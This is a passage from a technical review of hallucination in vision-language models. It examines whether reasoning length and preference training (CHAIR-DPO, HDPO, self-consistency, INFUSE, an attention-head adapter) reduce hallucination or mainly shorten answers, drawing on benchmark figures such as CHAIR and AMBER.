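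For one such model, R1-Onevision-7B, Ma and colleagues found a correlation above 0.96 between hallucination rates in the reasoning and in the answer. While the model wrote the answer, less than 4% of its attention went to the image and almost all of the rest went to its own reasoning. They conclude that errors pass from the reasoning into the answer. The correlation alone can't establish this, because a difficult image could cause errors in both.

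When a reasoning model writes a free description, its hallucination score can depend heavily on whether the evaluator includes the reasoning. *Reasoning Matters* (2026) reports that CHAIR_s was substantially higher in models' reasoning than in their final answers.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from. All eight did worse on five tests of visual perception. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the extra training changed more than how much the models wrote.

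Liu and colleagues therefore varied the length of the reasoning within each model. They capped the number of tokens, added the word "Wait" to prompt the model to continue, or altered the model's internal activity. To alter the activity, they averaged it separately over long and short reasoning, then added or subtracted a small multiple of the difference as the model wrote. Accuracy generally rose and then fell as the reasoning grew, and it peaked earlier on perception tests than on mathematics. Empty reasoning gave worse results than reasoning of normal length.

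Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, interrupted three models' reasoning at commas, full stops and line breaks and asked for an immediate answer. They used several tests, including HallusionBench, which includes yes-or-no questions about illusions, charts and edited images. On HallusionBench and MMStar, another visual benchmark, accuracy with full reasoning was more than 2% below the peak reached when reasoning was stopped earlier. This drop cancelled nearly all of the gain from reasoning.

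Tian and colleagues examined the mistakes of one model, Vision-R1, and found that 55% were errors of perception. In about a third of those, stopping earlier would have given the right answer. That fraction overstates what stopping early could achieve, because they counted a mistake as recoverable if the answer was right at any of the earlier stopping points. On a yes-or-no question, a model that keeps changing its answer will often be right at one of them by chance, and an evaluator who didn't know the correct answer couldn't tell which point to choose.

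Other results differ by model and by test. *MM-THEBench* (2026) found that longer reasoning was correlated with more hallucination, most clearly in large open models and less clearly in smaller ones. *AV-Reasoner* (2025) compared answers with and without written reasoning on questions about video and sound. Reasoning lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 82.5% on one hallucination test, from 45.6% to 35.6% on another, and by less than half a point on a third.

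Reasoning can have almost no effect on accuracy on POPE itself. *VisDoT* (2026) used 280 POPE questions and reported 84.29% accuracy for direct answers and 84.64% for step-by-step reasoning, a difference of one question. A more structured prompt, in which the model first checks what is visible, reached 86.07%, five more correct answers than with direct answering.

*When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) found a much larger gap on 1,000 adversarial POPE questions. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which answers directly, was right 87.4% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the reasoning version, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. But reasoning doesn't always have this effect, since GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking reasoned on 99% of the questions and scored 86.4%.

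The reasoning version of Qwen gave no clear "yes" or "no" to 221 of the 1,000 questions, usually after long reasoning. These questions accounted for most of the gap between the Qwen models. The average length was 60 tokens when the model correctly answered "yes", 74 when it wrongly answered "yes" and 124 when it reasoned but gave no clear answer. Longer reasoning went with worse results, but harder questions probably caused both.

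Singal counted the unsettled answers as wrong. They were more common for absent objects (31.4%) than for present ones (12.8%), so counting them differently changes the results a lot. The second and third rows below are calculated from those percentages.

| Treatment of the 221 unsettled answers | Accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 71.0% |
| Count them as "yes" | 77.4% |
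| Count them as "no" | 86.7% |
| Leave them out | 91.1% |

The last row covers only 78% of the questions, which makes the reasoning version look better than Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. When Singal removed the 20% of answers the Instruct model was least certain about, its accuracy rose to 94.1%. So when about a fifth of the questions are left out for each model, the Instruct model, which answers directly, is still more accurate.

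## Preference-trained models and the length of their answers

Yes-or-no questions can't replace free descriptions to test for hallucination, so developers who use preference training to reduce it usually report CHAIR, AMBER or Object HalBench scores as well. But if the rejected answers in the training data contain more errors and are also longer, the model can learn to write shorter answers as well as more accurate ones, and either change can improve those scores.

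### How preference pairs can teach brevity

Developers often build preference pairs by having a model write several answers to the same prompt, checking each for errors and preferring the one with fewer. This favours short answers even when their individual claims are no more reliable. Suppose a model names four objects in one answer about an image and eight in another, and each mention has a 10% chance of being wrong. The shorter answer will have fewer errors 43% of the time, the longer one will have fewer 17% of the time, and they will tie 40% of the time. If the developer discards the ties, the shorter answer is preferred in 72% of the remaining pairs.

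Ranking by the share of mentions that are wrong, as CHAIR_i does, reduces this bias toward shorter answers but doesn't remove it. In the same example, the shorter answer ranks higher in 57% of the untied pairs, because it is more likely to contain no errors and an error-free answer ranks above any answer with an error. The bias is probably stronger in real captions, where later mentions are less reliable, so longer answers also tend to have a higher share of errors.

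DPO can turn this imbalance into shorter answers through the end-of-sequence token. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the one that ends it. For example, a preferred answer might stop after three sentences, while the rejected one begins the same way but adds a fourth sentence about a chair that isn't in the image. The loss falls if the model becomes less likely to mention the chair, but also if it becomes more likely to stop after three sentences.

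Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) showed in *MDPO* that a model can learn much of what it learns from preference pairs even without seeing the images. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 pairs, once with the images and once without them. The two versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, a set of questions about images whose answers GPT-4 grades. Length is an obvious candidate for what the model learned from the text alone, since a model can learn to write less without images, but the result doesn't show which habits it picked up this way.

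Preference training can make one model say less but not another. In the same experiments, ordinary DPO lowered Bunny's coverage on AMBER from 75.6% to 74.1% but raised LLaVA-1.5's from 51.8% to 55.1%. Wang and colleagues then added pairs with the same answer but different images, so the model has to use the image to choose between them. With this change, the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers that contained a hallucination fell from 34.7% to 24.5%, and coverage stayed near its original level, at 52.4%. Bunny's hallucination rate fell further, from 64.9% to 37.7%, but its coverage dropped to 67.4%.

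### CHAIR as the training signal

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) uses CHAIR to decide which of two answers is better. Its method, CHAIR-DPO, starts from LLaVA-1.5-7B or LLaVA-MORE-8B, a similar model with a newer language component. The model writes two answers to each prompt in a large collection of conversations about images. An object detector lists the COCO objects in the image, and a program uses that list to compute CHAIR_i for both answers. The answer with the lower CHAIR_i becomes the preferred one.

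This makes the pairs easy to produce, but the detector's mistakes carry over into training. If the detector misses a real object, an answer that names it looks hallucinated, so the model may learn to leave out objects that are hard to detect. Compagnoni and colleagues also used CHAIR_i to select the final model, keeping the version with the lowest score on 500 held-out examples.

Compagnoni and colleagues discarded the nearly 90% of answer pairs in which both answers had the same CHAIR_i, leaving about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5 and 77,000 for LLaVA-MORE. Discarding ties avoids training on arbitrary labels, but it also removes every pair in which one answer correctly names one object and the other correctly names eight, because both have a CHAIR_i of zero. Such pairs could have taught the model that a fuller answer is better.

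Compagnoni and colleagues trained both models at three settings, with and without the tied pairs. In all six comparisons, removing the ties lowered the hallucination rate on AMBER and lowered coverage by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

Answers that name no COCO objects are also a problem, because CHAIR_i is then zero divided by zero. The paper doesn't explain how the program handles these answers. If the program gives them a zero, they score better than any answer that names a hallucinated object.

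The table shows the scores before and after training. A smaller β lets the trained model move further from the original. AMBER's Hal is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated object, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Hal | AMBER coverage | COCO CHAIR_i | COCO CHAIR_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.6 | 35.0 | 51.7 | 13.9 | 50.6 |
| with CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.5 | 3.8 | 18.4 | 48.7 | 5.8 | 20.8 |
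| with CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.7 | 46.6 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 8.1 | 38.4 | 53.2 | 14.4 | 51.2 |
| with CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.5 | 3.4 | 17.1 | 50.7 | 5.2 | 21.0 |
| with CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.2 | 2.6 | 14.2 | 49.7 | 3.1 | 11.8 |

Coverage fell in every case, by up to five points. Compagnoni and colleagues don't report answer lengths, but they print 12 captions from before and after training. Eleven of these became shorter, and one stayed at 90 words. The average length fell from 94 words to 67 for the six captions from LLaVA-1.5, and from 90 to 75 for the six from LLaVA-MORE. These captions are illustrations rather than a random sample, so the averages over all captions may differ.

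If the examples are typical, shorter captions explain only part of the improvement. A 29% cut in length would lower LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_s on COCO from 50.6% to about 39%, by the calculation used in earlier sections. Reaching 14.4% through length alone would require cutting the captions to less than a quarter of their original length, and none of the printed captions shrank that much.

That calculation assumes a constant error rate, so it understates what a model gains by dropping its unreliable last sentences. A comparison at equal coverage avoids the assumption. Yue and colleagues' training, which teaches LLaVA-1.5 to stop sooner, gave 49.1% coverage and a Hal of 22.7% on AMBER. CHAIR-DPO with β = 0.5 had almost the same coverage, 48.7%, and a Hal of 18.4%. CHAIR-DPO therefore seems to do somewhat more than teach the model when to stop.

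A model trained on a metric can also learn to exploit what the metric doesn't measure. Compagnoni and colleagues highlight new details in the trained models' captions, including a spreadsheet, a tree and contrails. None of these is among COCO's 80 categories, so CHAIR would not have penalised the model for inventing them. However, the scores also improved on AMBER, which has a much longer list of objects, so the gain isn't confined to the words that CHAIR counts.

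The models showed little sign of becoming better at recognising things in general. On the perception part of MME, a broad test of image understanding, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 1,474 to 1,519 with β = 0.2, but LLaVA-MORE's fell from 1,532 to 1,413.

### Asking for 800 words

If a trained model scores well only because it stops early, asking for a long answer should remove much of its advantage. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this on their method, HDPO, and on several earlier ones by adding "answer in 800 words" to a request for a detailed description of each AMBER image (*Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*).

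HDPO trains LLaVA-1.5 on about 22,000 pairs. The preferred answers are detailed captions, most of them by GPT-4V, and the rejected ones come from three procedures:

- **Distracted answers.** The model describes the image using only the parts that it normally pays least attention to.
- **Long answers.** The program removes the last two sentences of a caption of more than 300 tokens and lets the model continue from there. It does this in three rounds, adding a phrase that prompts the model for more detail.
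- **Misled answers.** The prompt begins with false statements about the image, and the model repeats or builds on them.

The two answers in each long-answer pair have the same opening, so the model has to learn from what comes late in the text. The pairs may still teach some brevity, because the program replaces two sentences with three rounds of new text, which could make a rejected answer longer than the preferred one.

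In the table below, the number before each arrow is from AMBER's usual test, and the number after it is from asking the model for 800 words. All the methods start from LLaVA-1.5-7B. HA-DPO uses corrected descriptions as the preferred answers and the model's own flawed descriptions as the rejected ones. SeVa and BPO create rejected answers by adding noise to the image, and BPO also inserts errors into correct answers.

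| Model | CHAIR | Hal | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.6 → 9.0 | 35.1 → 45.1 | 51.8 → 54.4 |
| HA-DPO | 6.4 → 7.5 | 29.9 → 37.6 | 49.7 → 52.9 |
| SeVa | 7.4 → 7.5 | 35.6 → 43.4 | 53.4 → 57.8 |
| BPO | 5.0 → 6.4 | 33.5 → 55.3 | 58.8 → 65.1 |
| HDPO | 3.3 → 3.4 | 15.8 → 21.4 | 50.2 → 54.7 |

(The paper labels the CHAIR column "CHAIR_s" in the 800-word test, but it also prints the formulas for CHAIR_s and CHAIR_i the wrong way round. The figures are almost certainly the share of named objects that are hallucinated.)

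HDPO keeps its advantage when the prompt asks for 800 words. It covers as many objects as the untrained model, but 21.4% of its answers contain a hallucination, compared with 45.1% of the untrained model's. These longer HDPO answers also have higher coverage (54.7% against 51.8%) and a lower Hal (21.4% against 35.1%) than the untrained model's answers on the usual test, so naming fewer objects can't explain the lower Hal.

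The evidence for HA-DPO is much weaker. On the usual test, it lowered Hal from 35.1% to 29.9%, but coverage also fell by about two points. With the 800-word request, its coverage rose to 52.9% and its Hal to 37.6%, both slightly above the untrained model's scores on the usual test (51.8% and 35.1%).

A straight line through the untrained model's two results allows a rough comparison of HA-DPO with the untrained model at equal coverage. At HA-DPO's coverage in the 800-word test, the line gives a Hal of about 39%, close to the measured 37.6%. At HA-DPO's usual coverage, it gives about 27%, slightly below the measured 29.9%. On this estimate, HA-DPO hallucinates about as often as the untrained model would if it named equally many objects. A line through two points is a crude guide, but for HDPO in the 800-word test it gives a Hal of 46%, more than twice what Fu and colleagues measured.

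BPO's results show how Hal can penalise a model for longer answers. With the 800-word request, BPO had the worst Hal of the five models, 55.3%, which Fu and colleagues describe as poor. But it also covered 65.1% of the annotated objects, nearly 11 points more than the untrained model, and 6.4% of the objects it mentioned were hallucinated, compared with 9.0% for the untrained model.

The test depends on the models writing more, and Fu and colleagues don't report answer lengths with these scores. Coverage rose by 2.6 to 6.3 points for every model, so the answers probably became longer, but nothing suggests that they all came near 800 words. The test is good evidence that HDPO's low scores don't depend on its usual stopping point, though it doesn't establish that the five models wrote equally long answers.

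Fu and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5 on fewer types of pairs and scored the results on COCO images. Training on only the misled answers gave a CHAIR_s of 51.2%, about the same as without preference training. Adding the long-answer pairs lowered it to 28.4%, and adding the distracted answers lowered it to 16.6%. Without coverage or length figures for these versions, it isn't clear how much of the large drop from adding the long-answer pairs came from shorter captions.

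### Pairs that require a fuller answer

*Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) tests more directly whether preference pairs make a model write less. The method uses a model's short answers to check its long ones. The model writes three detailed answers about an image, and a program turns each object in them into a question such as "Is there a knife in the image?" The same model answers these questions. Each "No" contradicts something the model wrote, so the answer with fewer contradictions becomes the preferred one. As with CHAIR-DPO, the researchers discard ties.

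This works because the model answers short questions more reliably. The researchers checked 100 such questions by hand for each of two models. When LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "No" about an object, it was right 94% of the time. They built 26,720 caption pairs for this model and added 19,844 pairs of answers to questions about images.

Counting contradictions favours short answers, as in the constructed example with four and eight objects. The researchers also tried dividing the count by the number of claims in the answer. With caption pairs only, Hal on AMBER was 14.6% for this ratio and 12.5% for the plain count, so they kept the count. They argue that a ratio dilutes serious errors in long answers. The count could also have lowered Hal by teaching the model to write shorter captions, and they don't report coverage for this comparison. But the count also did better on AMBER's yes-or-no questions,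 with an F1 of 83.3% against 80.3% for the ratio, and shorter captions wouldn't directly cause that.

A further test used only pairs in which the preferred answer made at least as many claims as the rejected one. This excluded 53% of the original pairs, in which the preferred answer had fewer contradictions but also made fewer claims.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER | Hal | Coverage | F1 on yes-or-no questions |
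|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.4 | 51.0 | 74.7 |
| Trained on all pairs | 10.3 | 50.2 | 85.2 |
| Trained only on pairs that meet the condition | 25.9 | 57.8 | 80.4 |

With the condition, coverage rose by 7.6 points and Hal by 15.6. The amount of content in the training pairs' answers therefore strongly affects both the amount of content in the trained model's answers and its hallucination score.

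The 15.6 points probably overstate what brevity contributed to the original result. In the remaining pairs, the preferred answer never makes fewer claims, so training on them pushes the model towards fuller answers instead of being neutral. The model was also trained on less than half as much data. A fairer test would keep equal numbers of pairs in which the preferred answer makes more claims and pairs in which it makes fewer.

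Even with the condition, the table shows that the trained model did better than the original on both measures, with Hal falling by 10.5 points and coverage rising by 6.8. The model could not have improved both just by saying less. The size of the drop in Hal is uncertain, however, because elsewhere the paper gives a Hal of 29.4% for LLaVA-1.5 before training, which would make the drop only 3.5 points.

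The researchers also compared hallucination at different answer lengths. They expressed length as a percentage of a maximum, using the same scale for each base model and its trained version. The trained models had better CHAIR scores than their base models, most clearly at lengths above 20% of the maximum.

A curve like this rules out more explanations than a single average does. If training had only made the model stop sooner, the trained and original models should hallucinate at similar rates when their answers are equally long. Instead, the trained LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated less at 80% of the maximum length than the original did at 40%.

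But the paper doesn't say how many words the maximum represents, so readers can't compare the curves with results from other studies. It also doesn't say whether the researchers cut the same answers at different points or grouped separate answers by length. If they grouped them, the longer answers may describe busier images. The curves also leave out coverage, so the trained model could be naming fewer objects in the same number of words. Over all its answers, LLaVA-NeXT's Hal fell from 49.5% to 32.4%, and its coverage from 63.1% to 59.7%.

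ROPE, which tests whether a model can identify several objects in an image, gives better evidence that training improved recognition, because a model can't raise its score by ending a caption early. On images with mixed types of objects, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 13.9% to 23.5%, while LLaVA-NeXT's rose only from 31.8% to 33.0%. The researchers warn that their training can make answers more cautious and less rich.

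### Equal average length

Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, report average answer lengths beside their scores. Their method, INFUSE, learns from preferred and rejected answers but doesn't use DPO. They took 2,000 examples from a dataset that Yu and colleagues built by correcting only the wrong segments of answers. Such pairs are less likely to teach brevity than pairs of answers that a model wrote separately.

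INFUSE trains a model in two stages. The first stage makes 100 copies of each image, each with 97% of the picture hidden, and averages the model's internal representations of them. Training pulls the representation of the full image towards this average, which should make it less sensitive to small changes. It also pulls the representation of the model's answer towards that of the corrected answer and away from those of flawed ones. The second stage matches images with their corrected answers and trains the model to write those answers.

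The second stage, which trains the model to write the corrected answers, could itself change how much the model says, as training on short COCO captions did for a LLaVA adapter. Most of the improvement in LLaVA-1.5's AMBER scores came in this stage. CHAIR fell from 7.8% to 7.3% after the first stage and to 4.2% after the second.

Sarker and colleagues compare INFUSE with ordinary DPO and CHiP, a DPO variant, on LLaVA-1.6-7B. All three are trained on the same data. Lengths are in tokens, and the Object HalBench rate is the share of answers with a hallucinated object.

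| Model | AMBER length | AMBER Hal | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench length | Object HalBench rate | Object HalBench coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 131 | 48.6 | 61.0 | 164 | 14.1 | 55.0 |
| with DPO | 127 | 41.4 | 57.1 | 160 | 14.0 | 52.8 |
| with CHiP | 124 | 25.7 | 55.4 | 151 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| with INFUSE | 125 | 24.3 | 68.1 | 164 | 4.9 | 51.1 |

Answer length also changed little on MMHal-Bench, the question set that Wang and colleagues used. Answers averaged 44 tokens before training, 42 with DPO and 45 with INFUSE.

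Sarker and colleagues conclude that INFUSE doesn't reduce hallucination by truncating answers, and the LLaVA-1.6 results support this. On AMBER, the answers became about 5% shorter, which by the earlier calculation would lower Hal from 48.6% to 47%, but the measured Hal was 24.3%. On Object HalBench, the average length didn't change.

Answers of similar length can still cover fewer objects, however. On Object HalBench, INFUSE's answers were as long as the original model's, but their coverage of the annotated objects was about four points lower. On AMBER, DPO shortened answers by only 3%, but coverage also fell by about four points. A model can keep its answers long by adding remarks that carry little risk of hallucination. In one example from the paper, the INFUSE version of LLaVA-1.6 describes a child in a field and then adds that the image contains no visible text or distinguishing marks.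 The original model's description doesn't include this remark.

INFUSE's results are better on AMBER, where coverage rose by seven points and Hal halved. The two benchmarks use different images and lists of objects, which may be why coverage rose on one and fell on the other. On AMBER, at least, neither shorter answers nor fewer mentions of real objects can explain the improvement.

An average can also hide changes in individual answers. If a model wrote less about difficult images and more about easy ones, its average answer length could stay the same while its hallucination rate fell. That might be useful behaviour, but detecting it would require comparing the two models' answers image by image.

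The most dramatic result came from INFUSE, which lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers with a hallucinated object on Object HalBench from 46.3% to 5.1%. Sarker and colleagues report average answer length (162 tokens) and coverage on this benchmark (49.0%) for the trained model but not the original. A modest cut in length wouldn't explain so large an improvement, but readers can't tell whether the model's answers became shorter or covered less after training.

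The starting score is also doubtful. Sarker and colleagues give Object HalBench scores of 46.3% of answers and 22.6% of mentions for the 7B model, but Wang and colleagues give the same scores for the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B. For the 7B model, Wang and colleagues list 53.6% from earlier work and 54.7% from their own test. If the 46.3% and 22.6% belong to the 13B model, the 7B model's improvement could be bigger than reported.

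Length matters even more for the third model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. After INFUSE, its answers averaged 128 tokens on AMBER and 162 on Object HalBench, almost the same as the two LLaVA models. Sarker and colleagues don't report its original length, but Xie and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B wrote 317 words on average when asked for a detailed description. The prompts and token limits may differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the training may have shortened this model's answers a lot, which could explain part of the fall in its AMBER Hal from 26.5% to 13.0%. Its coverage of the objects that AMBER lists rose from 62.3% to 67.4% despite any shortening.

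### Four methods on the same base model

All four methods have AMBER scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The papers' main results show nearly the same scores for the model before preference training, so the methods can be roughly compared. None of those results include the model's average answer length on AMBER both before and after training.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR | Hal | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.6–7.8 | 35.0–36.4 | 51.0–51.8 |
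| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.7 | 46.6 |
| HDPO | 3.3 | 15.8 | 50.2 |
| Self-consistency, all pairs | 2.0 | 10.3 | 50.2 |
| Self-consistency, fuller answers preferred | not reported | 25.9 | 57.8 |
| INFUSE | 4.2 | 28.2 | 61.1 |

Every trained model has a lower Hal score than the untrained one, but among the trained models, the two with the highest coverage also have the highest Hal scores. Ranking the trained models by Hal alone would put INFUSE last, although it names more real objects than the others.

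Treating AMBER's averages as if they came from one large pool of objects gives a rough estimate of how many hallucinated objects come with the extra coverage. For every 100 annotated objects, the self-consistency model trained on all pairs names about 50 and adds one hallucinated object. INFUSE names about 61 and adds 2.7, while the untrained model names about 51 and adds 4.3. Compared with the self-consistency model, INFUSE names about 11 more real objects and about 1.7 more false ones, and its Hal score is worse.

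## A LLaVA intervention that halved caption length

Published results rarely show how much of an improvement came from shorter answers, because many papers leave out average length, coverage or both. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) report both in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*. Their intervention halved the length of LLaVA-1.5's captions. They also ran the modified and unmodified models with three token budgets, which lets readers estimate how much the unmodified model's scores improve just from stopping its captions sooner.

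### Changing 32 attention heads

An attention head is a small unit inside a language model that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token, including image tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Sandhu and colleagues looked for the heads most closely associated with hallucination and changed only those.

They first had LLaVA caption 200 COCO images and recorded how much of each attention head's attention went to the image whenever the model named an object. They shortlisted the heads whose attention to the image dropped most for hallucinated objects compared with real ones. Then they switched off heads one at a time, including some not on the shortlist, and measured how much this changed the probability of the hallucinated words. They kept the 32 heads with the largest effect.

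Sandhu and colleagues then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an otherwise fixed model, and restricted it to those 32 heads. They used a DPO-style loss, with a human caption from COCO as the preferred answer in each pair and a LLaVA caption containing a hallucination as the rejected one. They point out that COCO captions are much shorter than LLaVA's, so training on these pairs also pushes the model toward shorter captions.

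The last part is a penalty that applies while the model writes. At each step, a program computes g, the share of the 32 heads' attention that goes to the image. If g is below 0.08, every word on a list of COCO objects gets a lower score:

new score = old score − 10 × (0.08 − g)

The penalty is largest, at 0.8, when none of the attention goes to the image. That maximum multiplies an object word's odds relative to other words by about 0.45, which makes doubtful objects less likely without ruling them out.

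### The main result

Sandhu and colleagues tested the model on 400 other COCO images with the prompt "Describe this image in detail."

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 37.0 | 15.6 | 61.1 |
| Penalty only | 31.0 | 14.1 | 62.1 |
| Adapter only | 26.5 | 10.4 | 27.6 |
| Adapter and penalty | 23.0 | 9.6 | 29.6 |

With the adapter and the penalty together, CHAIR_s fell by 38% and CHAIR_i by 39%. Captions became 52% shorter, and coverage fell from 78% to 70%. Sandhu and colleagues describe the modified model as more conservative and say that this comparison isn't length-matched.

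Only the penalty left caption length almost unchanged, and its effect is much less certain. The six-point fall in CHAIR_s was statistically significant, but the fall in CHAIR_i could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). With budgets of 64 and 128 tokens, the penalty lowered CHAIR_s by only 1.3 and 2 points. Most of the improvement came with the adapter, which also shortened the captions.

How much of the improvement shortening explains depends on whether length is measured in words or object mentions. By the calculation used in earlier sections, halving the number of words would lower CHAIR_s from 37% to about 20%, a larger drop than the 14 points measured. But the captions lost about half their words and only a tenth of their coverage, so they must have named more objects per word. If object mentions also fell by a tenth, the same calculation gives a CHAIR_s of about 34%, and shortening would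 explain only 3 of the 14 points. Both estimates probably understate the effect of shortening, since the calculation assumes a constant error rate.

The unmodified model's captions were also shorter than usual in this test, averaging 61 words compared with 84 when the limit was 128 tokens. The modified model's scores are identical to those in its 80-token test, so the main test almost certainly had a limit of about 80 tokens too. Such a limit cuts far more from the unmodified model's captions than from the modified model's.

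### Cutting the unmodified captions

Lowering the token budget shortens a model's captions without changing the model. This is a baseline for any method that shortens captions, because cutting off text can't improve what a model recognises. If the model always picks the most probable next word, a smaller budget gives the same text as cutting the finished caption. With beam search, the text may differ because the budget can affect which candidate is chosen.

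Sandhu and colleagues ran both models with budgets of 64, 80 and 128 tokens on the same 400 images. In the table, "modified" means the model with both the adapter and the penalty.

| Token budget | Model | Average words | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Unmodified | 49.5 | 28.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 | Modified | 27.9 | 21.5 | 9.1 |
| 80 | Unmodified | 60.8 | 36.5 | 13.8 |
| 80 | Modified | 29.6 | 23.0 | 9.6 |
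| 128 | Unmodified | 84.2 | 51.3 | 17.9 |
| 128 | Modified | 43.7 | 21.5 | 9.2 |

Cutting the budget from 128 to 64 tokens lowered the unmodified model's CHAIR_s by 45% and its CHAIR_i by 41%. The results in *ONLY* show an even larger drop in CHAIR_s for the same model and budgets, so the effect isn't limited to this test.

With 128 tokens, the modified model's CHAIR_s is 58% lower than the unmodified model's (about 30 percentage points), and its CHAIR_i is 49% lower (about 9 points). Cutting the unmodified model's captions to 64 tokens lowers the scores by about 23 and 7 points, roughly four fifths of the modified model's improvement.

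The two models' captions are closer in length when the modified model has a budget of 128 tokens and the unmodified model has 64. They then average 43.7 and 49.5 words, respectively. On these captions, the modified model's CHAIR_s is 23% lower (21.5% against 28.0%) and its CHAIR_i is 14% lower (9.2% against 10.7%). Sandhu and colleagues don't make this comparison, and the relative reductions are calculated from the table.

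The difference in CHAIR_i is small enough to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the unmodified model with 64 tokens is 8.6% to 12.7%, which includes the modified model's 9.2%. For CHAIR_s, the interval is 23.8% to 32.3%, and the modified model's 21.5% is just below it. Sandhu and colleagues give no intervals for the modified model in these runs.

The unmodified captions are still about six words longer. Extending a straight line through the unmodified model's results at 64 and 80 tokens down to 43.7 words gives a CHAIR_s of 23.6% and a CHAIR_i of 9.0%. By that estimate, the modified model is about two points better on CHAIR_s and no better on CHAIR_i. The estimate is rough because the line extends beyond the measured lengths.

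### Problems with the cut captions

A caption cut off by a token limit may end mid-sentence. The first 45 words of a 90-word caption may also mention different objects from a complete 45-word caption. Asking the unmodified model for a short description would give complete captions, although changing the prompt could affect the score in other ways.

Coverage isn't matched either, because Sandhu and colleagues report it only for the main test. The modified model may name more objects than the unmodified one in the same number of words, as it did in the main test. If so, matching on words understates its improvement.

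But oddly, when the limit rose from 64 to 128 tokens, the modified model's captions grew by 16 words on average while the number containing a hallucinated object stayed at 86 out of 400. The extra tokens can add only about 50 words to a caption, so at least roughly a third of the captions must have continued past the first limit. For the unmodified model, the same increase added 93 captions with hallucinations.

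Either the modified model's extra text was very accurate or it named few new objects. If it was mostly filler, comparing 43.7 words with 49.5 makes the modified model look better than it is, because many of its 43.7 words had no chance of introducing a hallucinated object. Repetition, which Zheng and colleagues noticed in captions from the PAI method, can have this effect. Wu, Zhang and Song (2026) point out in *Rethinking Visual Neglect* that repetition also lowers CHAIR_i, because every repeat of a real object counts as another correct mention. Sandhu and colleagues don't report how much their captions repeat, but coverage at each budget would show whether the extra text named anything new.

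The 80-token results also raise doubts. The adapter alone had a CHAIR_s of 26.5% with a limit of 80 tokens and 22.3% with a limit of 128. If the model always picked the most probable next word, as the baseline did, a higher limit could only have added to each caption, so CHAIR_s could not have fallen. Something other than the token limit must have differed between the runs, and it changed the score by about four points, twice the advantage estimated above.

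### Why an equal budget doesn't give equal length

A token limit shortens only the captions that would have exceeded it. With the same 64-token limit, the unmodified model used nearly all of its tokens and averaged 49.5 words per caption, while the modified model often stopped earlier on its own and averaged 27.9.

Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge this but still see the results as evidence against a simple length effect, mainly because their method still reduces CHAIR_s by 23% at 64 tokens and by 58% at 128. They suggest that the unmodified model drifts away from the image as it generates more tokens and that their method prevents this.

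Early stopping alone would also produce an advantage that grows with the token budget. If the unmodified model were always stopped at 64 tokens, its CHAIR_s would be 28% at every budget. Compared with the same model without the early stop, that is a reduction of 0% with a 64-token budget, 23% with 80 and 45% with 128. The modified model's growing advantage could therefore come from better recognition or earlier stopping.

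The 23% reduction at the 64-token limit is better evidence because the hypothetical early stopper has no advantage there. But the modified captions were also 22 words shorter. If mentions fell in proportion to words, that difference would lower CHAIR_s from 28% to about 17%, well below the measured 21.5%.

### The random-head control

To check whether the choice of heads matters, Sandhu and colleagues trained a second adapter on 32 randomly chosen heads, using the same pairs and settings. They took the same number from each layer as before and excluded the original 32. In a separate test on 200 images, CHAIR_s was 40% and CHAIR_i 13.1% with the random heads, no better than the unmodified model, compared with 10% and 5.4% with the selected heads.

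This is good evidence that the effect depends on which heads get the adapter, and not only on the adapter's size, but it doesn't show what the selected heads do. They may help the model check objects against the image, or they may have more influence on its writing, including when it stops. Sandhu and colleagues chose them partly because switching them off had a large effect on the model's output. An adapter on less influential heads might fail to learn the short COCO style, which would be enough to keep its CHAIR scores high.

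Caption lengths would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report them for this test. If the random-head adapter also shortened captions to about 28 words and CHAIR_s stayed at 40%, that would be strong evidence for better recognition. If its captions stayed long, the control would show only that training can shorten captions through the selected heads but not through random ones.

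The selected-head adapter also did much better here than in the main test, where its CHAIR_s was 26.5%. The difference is too large to be chance, and harder images don't explain it, because the unmodified model scored about the same on both sets. The adapter or the settings probably differed between the two tests, which makes the missing caption lengths more important.

Sandhu and colleagues say the most important missing control is a fully length-matched comparison in which people judge caption quality. They suggest forcing the unmodified model to match their method's average caption length, though matching each caption separately would be stricter. They also propose comparing their method with ordinary DPO and with an adapter on all the heads, both at matched length. Without these comparisons, it isn't clear that restricting the training to 32 heads is better than training the whole model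 on the same short captions.

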